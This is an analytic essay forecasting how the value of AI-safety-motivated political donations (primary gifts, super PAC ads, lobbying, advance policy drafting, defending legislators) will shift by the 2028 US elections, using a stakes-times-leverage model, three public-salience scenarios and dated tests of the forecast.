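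Most of the money will take months to arrive. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 for much of theirs, according to Canelakes. Both dates fall before the 2028 primaries.

Other AI fortunes could add to the money available. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. Neither forecast is about political giving. A commenter on Neyman's update suggested that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of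 AI safety work, could support Bores through Public First, but believed that it usually avoids candidates to protect its reputation.

The new money should be safer than Sam Bankman-Fried's was. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that Anthropic has a real product and revenue, and that nobody could reclaim gifts of honestly earned shares the way FTX gifts were reclaimed after its collapse. The amount still depends on the share price, which was below $88 on 23 November. Fortune reported that by 4 December the price was about 45% above the offer price, or roughly $120.

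### One channel or many?

Leicht thinks the current safety organisations cannot use so much money well. There are only a few, and they rely on similar tactics and allies. Their donors disagree about whether companies should release their best models and whether the government should take over the companies. Donors who can't find an organisation that shares their views must fund the nearest substitute or not donate.

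Leicht proposes building many separate organisations and super PACs. A right-wing presidential candidate might listen to a safety donor with no ties to the Democratic establishment, while a left-wing populist might refuse to meet anyone connected to an AI company. Separate groups could make the case to each of them. Leicht also thinks a single well-known network is easy to attack, because opponents can raise money against it and spend in every race it enters.

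Leicht also expects diminishing returns. Once a group has found a message that persuades some politicians and has enough money to support them, further spending would go mainly towards winning elections, which is much harder. Starting a new group for politicians whom nobody has reached would then be better.

Supporters of concentrating the money reply that a single, well-funded strategy is more likely to succeed in politics. In Leicht's account of their case, Democrats will lead on regulating technology but cannot win without unions, child-safety groups and public opinion, so safety donors should join that alliance or spend their money elsewhere. Several small networks might also duplicate one another's advertising research or back opposite sides of the same bill. Leicht accepts that safety groups would sometimes fight one another, but prefers that to their agreeing on a policy that might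 turn out badly.

Lorenz's study of bills in Congress gives Leicht's view some support, because committee action was associated with the variety of a bill's supporters but not with their number. But the study measured variety across industries and causes, and a legislator may see ten super PACs funded by employees of one company as a single interest. New groups also need time to earn trust, and Leicht warns that people in Washington are suspicious of newcomers who spend heavily. The best compromise may be a handful of groups with different political roots, each large enough to employ respected staff. Donors would gain less from splitting the money further.

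### Give now or later?

Neyman's *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* (2025) works through this choice for one candidate. Wiener entered the race for Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat before she had said whether she would retire. Neyman estimated a 60% chance that she would retire, and gave Wiener a 45% chance of winning if she did and a 10% chance if she stayed. The table shows each benefit as a percentage of the value of giving the same amount to Bores on the day he launched his campaign.

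| Benefit | Give at once | Wait, and give only if Pelosi retires |
|---|---|---|
| Helping Wiener win | 58% | 38% |
| Encouraging Pelosi to retire | 6% | None |
| Rewarding Wiener's work on AI safety | 11% | 8% |
| Using the money elsewhere if Pelosi stays | None | 40% of the value of that use |
| Total | 75% | 46%, plus 40% of the value of the other use |

Waiting to give to Wiener was the best choice only if the donor's other use of the money was worth between 72% and 77% of a launch-day gift to Bores. Below that range, it was better to give to Wiener immediately, and above it, the donor should not have given to him at all. Pelosi announced her retirement about two weeks later, so a donor who had waited would have lost little. The result depended heavily on the 60%, which Neyman called a guess based on very little information.

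Campaign deadlines are another reason to give early. In December 2025, Neyman estimated that gifts to Bores that month were about 25 times as good as gifts to standard AI safety charities, but that gifts made after 31 December would be worth almost 50% less. Campaigns report their fundraising every quarter, and endorsers look at the totals.

Donors can't carry over an unused contribution limit, so someone who gave nothing to a 2026 candidate cannot give a 2028 candidate $14,000 to make up for it. Gifts to super PACs have no legal limit, so large donors can wait for a better opportunity. Neyman expected two or three candidates in 2027 and 2028 to be about as good as Bores and Wiener, and thought a Republican champion of AI safety could be an excellent one.

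Donors who wait can also invest the money. Stein-Perlman's *Most Anthropic equity that will ever be used for longtermist philanthropy* argues that donors should sell most of these shares quickly and invest the money elsewhere. If Anthropic succeeds, a dollar might buy more safety work because donors have better access to AI models that can do it, or less because Anthropic has already done the easiest of that work itself. Other investments are risky too. An AI-focused hedge fund that Stein-Perlman had cited for its high returns later crashed.

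If hundreds of millions of dollars arrive in 2027, organisations may need money most just before then. Leicht wants established philanthropies to fund new groups now, so that the groups have staff and a reputation by the time Anthropic employees can sell their shares. Employees could help by promising future gifts, and those with cash today could cover the costs until the gifts arrive. But a group that hires based on these promises takes a risk, because donors can change their minds and Anthropic's share price swung by more than $30 in its first three days of trading.

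## How is the value of safety-motivated giving likely to change by the 2028 elections?

By the 2028 elections, a dollar of super PAC advertising will probably be worth less than half as much to a safety donor as it was at the end of 2026. A dollar spent on drafting policy in advance could be worth nearly twice what it was then. Gifts to candidates in primaries should keep most of their value. These forecasts depend on judgement as well as evidence, and a few assumptions affect them much more than the rest.

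### Four factors

We can write the value of one more dollar as a product:

*V* = *K* × *s* × *a* × *f*

where

- *K* is the stakes, meaning how much better the future would be if the government made the coming decisions as the donor wishes, allowing for the chance that it makes no decision at all;
- *s* is sensitivity, meaning how much a dollar would raise the chance that the donor's side wins if nobody else on that side were giving;
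- *a* is addition, meaning the share of that effect that remains once other donors have paid for the best opportunities, or given less because of the new gift;
- *f* is fit, meaning the share of *K* that the donor gets if the side wins. It is 1 if the side wants exactly what the donor wants, and negative if the resulting law does harm.

The donor's leverage is the product of the last three factors. If the stakes double while leverage falls by two-thirds, a donated dollar loses a third of its value.

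Growing public attention to AI raises the stakes, because Congress is more likely to pass legislation when voters are watching. More capable AI also raises the stakes, whether or not voters notice.

How growing public concern changes the influence of money depends on the decision. Voters may settle whether Congress regulates AI, which would reduce money's effect on that decision. The attention model suggests that money could at first become more useful with wavering legislators, but the best direct evidence, from the copyright bills, shows its influence falling. Money could gain influence over clauses that few voters follow, because there would be a bill to put them in.

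Each donation adds less as more donors and groups join. This will probably happen even if voters lose interest, since newly rich AI employees will have money to give. Opponents may also respond. Leicht argues that they can derail a conspicuous spending campaign for a fraction of its cost, so a bigger effort meets more resistance.

Fit usually falls as well, because a broader alliance has more goals. A donor can limit this loss by circulating a good clause before the alliance starts bargaining.

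### The calendar for 2027 and 2028

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 258 House seats. An election-night count in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) gave them 53 Senate seats, including two held by independents.

These majorities are too small to override a veto by President Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even with every Democrat in favor, it would need up to 32 Republicans in the House and 14 in the Senate. An ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so it would still need up to seven Republicans there.

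Democrats plan many AI bills, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. Chuck Schumer, the likely Senate majority leader, wants to protect consumers from electricity costs linked to data centres. Lori Trahan plans bills on independent testing of leading models and on companies' liability for harm. Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent AI regulator. Committees will also be able to make executives testify.

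Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that AI legislation is much more likely than people expect. Mills thinks a crisis could overcome the president's opposition, and that Democrats could try adding AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year. Using these bills suits safety donors, because a short clause on testing could pass inside a defence bill without attracting much public attention. Supporters of preemption can also try to add their own clauses to these bills.

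Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto creates an opening for light rules. The threat could also tempt Democrats to pass strict bills that they know Trump will reject. Voting for a doomed bill carries little political risk for a legislator, so donors should be cautious about treating such a vote as a sign of influence.

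Democrats have not settled on an approach to AI regulation. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a split in June between those who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that the party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver safeguards.

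| When | What happens | Why it matters to safety donors |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The new Congress begins, and unfinished bills lapse | Sponsors can change a bill's text before reintroducing it |
| By 1 October 2027 | Congress is due to fund the government for another year | The budget affects how many AI testers the government can employ |
| Summer to December, both years | Congress writes the annual defence bill | Either side can try to add an AI clause |
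| Early 2028 | Presidential primaries begin | Candidates need positions on AI before this |
| March to September 2028 | Congressional primaries | Capped gifts probably have their greatest effect on who wins |
| 7 November 2028 | Presidential and congressional elections | Voters choose who can pass or veto a law in 2029 |
| January 2029 | The new Congress and president take office | The threat of a veto may end |

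Trump cannot run again, so neither party will have a sitting president on the ballot. The Transformer series that published Trahan's essay also covers Gavin Newsom, Kamala Harris, Jon Ossoff, JD Vance and Marco Rubio as possible candidates. Newsom, who vetoed California's stricter safety bill and signed the milder one, has the clearest record on severe risks. Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Both could change their positions substantially by 2028, especially if they believe another headline in the series, that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown.

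The industry's network is in poor shape at the start of this period. Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* describes a coalition of more than 50 groups that asks politicians to refuse the network's money.

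The AI industry's donors could still refill its super PACs in a week. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterms, including gifts from Anthropic. But the companies may be less hostile to a federal law than they were. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation in September 2026. Trump dismissed the warnings as a "SICK conspiracy". Until January 2029, the president may be a bigger obstacle to a safety law than the industry's super PACs, and advertising in congressional races has little influence over a president who cannot run again.

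### Three scenarios

Concern is already so high that it can't tell us much about 2028. The September article cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". Yet fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote when a New York Times/Siena poll let them choose any answer, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*. That second question has far more room to move, so it defines the scenarios:

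- **Salience stays low** (40% likely). The share naming AI never exceeds 2% before the 2028 elections.
- **Salience rises steadily** (40%). The share peaks between 2% and 10%.
- **Salience jumps** (20%). The share passes 10%, probably within weeks of an AI disaster or a wave of job losses.

The probabilities are guesses. AI's salience has stayed low through three years of high public concern, which favours the first scenario. But AI is affecting more people's work and bills, and public attention can rise quickly, as it did in January 2026, when attention to immigration enforcement surged in about a week.

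The stakes, *K*, are set to 1 for the end of 2026. They rise to 1.3 if salience stays low, 2 if it rises steadily and 4 if it jumps. The table gives the other factors as *s* × *a* × *f*, also relative to the end of 2026. Its second column compares the uses, counting a dollar of super PAC advertising at the end of 2026 as 1.

| Use of money | Value at end of 2026 | Salience stays low | Salience rises steadily | Salience jumps |
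|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped gifts in primaries | 4 | 1.0 × 0.8 × 1.0 | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 |
| Super PAC advertising | 1 | 1.0 × 0.5 × 1.0 | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6 |
| Lobbying and access | 2 | 1.2 × 0.7 × 1.0 | 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6 |
| Drafting policy in advance | 3 | 1.2 × 0.8 × 1.0 | 1.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 2.0 × 0.6 × 0.7 |
| Defending politicians under attack | 1 | 1.3 × 0.7 × 1.0 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 |

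Capped gifts start at 4 because Neyman estimates that super PAC spending is worth about a quarter as much as early direct gifts. This value applies only to unusually good candidates. The other starting values are judgements. Lobbying gets 2 because there is experimental evidence that donors gain access but little evidence that access changes laws. Drafting gets 3 because few groups compete to write technical clauses. Defence gets 1 because the industry had mostly stopped attacking by November.

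A dollar's value in 2028 is its starting value multiplied by *K* and the three factors. For super PAC advertising with steadily rising salience, that is 1 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.3.

| Use of money | Salience stays low | Salience rises steadily | Salience jumps | Weighted average | Change from end of 2026 | Confidence in the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped gifts in primaries | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 | Down 10% | Low |
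| Super PAC advertising | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Down 60% | High |
| Lobbying and access | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | Down 7% | Low |
| Drafting policy in advance | 3.7 | 5.7 | 10.1 | 5.8 | Up 90% | Moderate |
| Defending politicians under attack | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Down 30% | Moderate |

#### If salience stays low

This scenario would look much like late 2026. In September of that year, leading figures were warning of catastrophe, but the only AI measure Congress could plausibly have passed before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). The stakes will be a little higher because AI systems will be more capable and Democrats will run the committees.

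Capped gifts remain the best use of money. An advertisement or a first-day fundraising total can still introduce a candidate whom voters don't know, and newly wealthy donors do little to crowd out a gift that the law limits to $7,000. The crypto industry's record in 2026 is weak evidence for concentrating on primaries. White found that the industry spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries, $30.8 million of it supporting winners, while its main network lost three of four competitive general-election races. The evidence is weak because several Republicans the industry backed lost in November due to Democrats' strong year, and the industry may have been better at choosing candidates in the spring.

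Lobbying becomes a little more effective, since more committee chairs will want to write AI bills. Defending legislators against industry attacks is worth the most in this scenario. Voters who rarely think about AI won't protect a legislator who is attacked for sponsoring a safety bill, so the industry could make legislators afraid to sponsor them again with a few well-chosen attacks.

#### If salience rises steadily

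If public concern about AI grew, candidates would adopt similar positions on it, as Bores and Lasher did in New York, so a donor's choice between them would matter less. Voters would also protect more politicians from the industry without a donor's help. Super PAC advertising would lose the most value, because anyone with money can buy it, and unions, Democratic committees and climate groups would be buying it too.

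Legislators would be more eager to hear from AI experts, but more groups would be asking for meetings, and many would want help with layoffs or power bills. A safety donor's lobbying would therefore be about as persuasive as before, but less of the resulting policy would address safety.

Help with drafting legislation would become more valuable because several committees would be writing bills at once, and their staff would need text. Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that spreading ideas before an issue becomes prominent takes only careful policy work and a little well-aimed political spending. Leicht advises working out what a politician will want to do once voters care, then supplying a better version of it. For instance, a left-wing populist who is bound to propose something on AI and jobs could start from a sound plan. Leicht thinks rules on the most advanced models need precision,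 so it is better to settle their text while few people are watching. Companies have a reason to cooperate, because they may otherwise face harsher rules written in anger.

This advice has a drawback for democracy, as Leicht admits. Donors and companies would settle rules before most voters had a say. A donor can reduce this problem by publishing drafts and disclosing who funded them, though publicity also gives opponents more time to organise.

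#### If salience jumps

After a disaster, Congress would probably act quickly, and donors would have little influence over whether it did, since advertisements urging action would only repeat the news. Legislators passed new gun laws within about a month of the Parkland and Uvalde shootings. Nobody can recruit a team, consult engineers and write a testing standard in that time, so a draft that already existed would be very valuable.

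The cause of the jump affects fit more than it affects any other factor. If an AI-enabled cyberattack caused it, voters and safety donors would want similar things, so drafting would have a fit of about 1 and a value of about 14. If mass layoffs caused it, Congress would turn to benefits, retraining and taxes, and might leave out a draft on biological weapons. With a fit of 0.4, drafting would have a value of about 6, still more than any other use. The table uses the midpoint, 0.7.

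The White House might also act before Congress. Hashim and Irwin report that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has commissioned a report on the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models, and ordered work on ways to report incidents. A draft would therefore be more useful while Trump is president if it could become either an executive order or a law.

Donors have to pay for drafts before they know which scenario they are in, because the drafts must exist before the jump. They also have to make early primary gifts without knowing. They can hold money for defence until later, and that reserve may discourage attacks even if no one spends it.

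### Which assumptions change the ranking?

Drafting leads by a wide margin on average, but **halving any one of its factors would put it behind capped gifts**, at 2.9 against 3.6. Two plausible errors in the estimate could do this. AI might change so fast that half of the drafts are useless when Congress wants them. Or charities might pay for the work anyway, since they can fund and publish research on testing methods, and most of Anthropic's new wealth is going to charity. In that case, political donors should pay for what charities can't easily do, such as pressing a committee to adopt particular wording.

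The figure for capped gifts might also be too low. The table assumes the same stakes for every use, but someone elected in November 2028 takes office in 2029, possibly with a president willing to sign AI laws. If this makes the stakes for primaries 1.6 times as high as the table assumes, capped gifts are worth as much as drafting. A draft can also be used in 2029 if it is still current, so the adjustment should probably be smaller than 1.6 times.

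The value of defence depends more on what the industry does than on voters. Suppose Leading the Future attacked five sponsors of a testing bill and nobody had yet responded. The first million dollars of help might then be worth five times the figure in the table. Defence would then be the best use of money if salience were low, but it would still be worth much less than drafting if salience were rising.

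Drafting is worth more than capped gifts unless salience is more than 90% likely to stay low, so the comparison depends little on the exact probabilities of the scenarios.

The best use of a gift depends heavily on its size, because the ranking applies to the next dollar and the top uses have room for only a limited amount of money. Twenty specialists at $500,000 each, including support staff, would cost $10 million a year, and there may not be many more people who understand both AI testing and legislation. A donor with $100 million to spend would run out of good drafting projects, and lobbying and advertising have much lower returns. Such a donor could reasonably keep much of the money for 2029 or give it to something other than politics.

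### Could the stakes grow faster than leverage shrinks?

A safety donor may object that having less influence matters little if AI becomes far more dangerous. A donor with half as much influence over a decision should still give more if the decision is ten times as important.

The objection's arithmetic is right. Averaged over the three scenarios, leverage falls to 53% of its 2026 level for capped gifts, 27% for super PAC advertising and 93% for drafting. If the stakes grew by the same multiple in every scenario, capped gifts would be worth more than in 2026 once the stakes passed 1.9 times their 2026 level. Advertising would require 3.6 times, and drafting only a slight increase. If the stakes grew tenfold, even advertising would be worth nearly three times as much as in 2026.

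But the stakes probably won't grow by the same multiple in every scenario. In the forecast, they grow 2.1 times on average, but the value of capped gifts still falls by 10% because the stakes are highest after a jump in salience, when a donor's leverage is lowest. Multiplying average stakes by average leverage ignores this relationship and would have given a 12% rise.

High stakes could come without low leverage. Suppose AI systems become much more dangerous in ways that experts see but voters don't. Salience would stay low, donors would keep most of their leverage, and the stakes might be five times as high instead of 1.3 times. Every use of political money would be far more valuable than in the table. This is the most serious challenge to the forecast, because the public may get little warning of the severe risks that worry safety donors.

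High stakes also raise the value of other ways to reduce risk, such as research on controlling AI systems, so they don't automatically favour politics. They change the ranking of political uses only if they raise the value of some more than others. If the most important decisions come in 2027, or companies make them without waiting for Congress, money for the 2028 elections will arrive too late. The objection is a good reason to spend more in total and to spend some of it sooner, but not to buy more advertisements in a crowded race.

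### What would prove the forecast wrong?

The following observations would each count against a particular part of the forecast.

- **31 July 2027.** Super PACs' mid-year reports are due. If Leading the Future has raised more than $50 million since January and is attacking sponsors of safety bills, defence is worth more than the forecast implies.
- **30 September 2027.** The FRONTIER Act started with only five cosponsors. If a successor has more than 50, including at least 15 Republicans, while fewer than 2% of voters name AI as their top issue, then legislators are easier to persuade at low salience than the forecast assumes.
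- **31 December 2027.** If Trump has signed a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, without a disaster beforehand, the stakes in the two calmer scenarios are too low.
- **30 September 2028.** The congressional primaries will be over. Take 20 in which AI super PACs spent at least $1 million on a candidate whom forecasters had given an even chance before the spending. If 15 or more of those candidates won, advertising is probably worth more than the forecast implies, since luck alone would produce such a result only about 2% of the time. The super PACs might also have spotted strong candidates early.
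- **31 October 2028.** If more than 5% of voters name AI as their top issue but safety donors still supply most of the money for regulation, crowding has been slower than expected, and addition is too low.
- **Six months after any major AI disaster.** If Congress or the White House has adopted new rules for advanced AI and took none of the text from drafts written beforehand, the case for drafting is much weaker.
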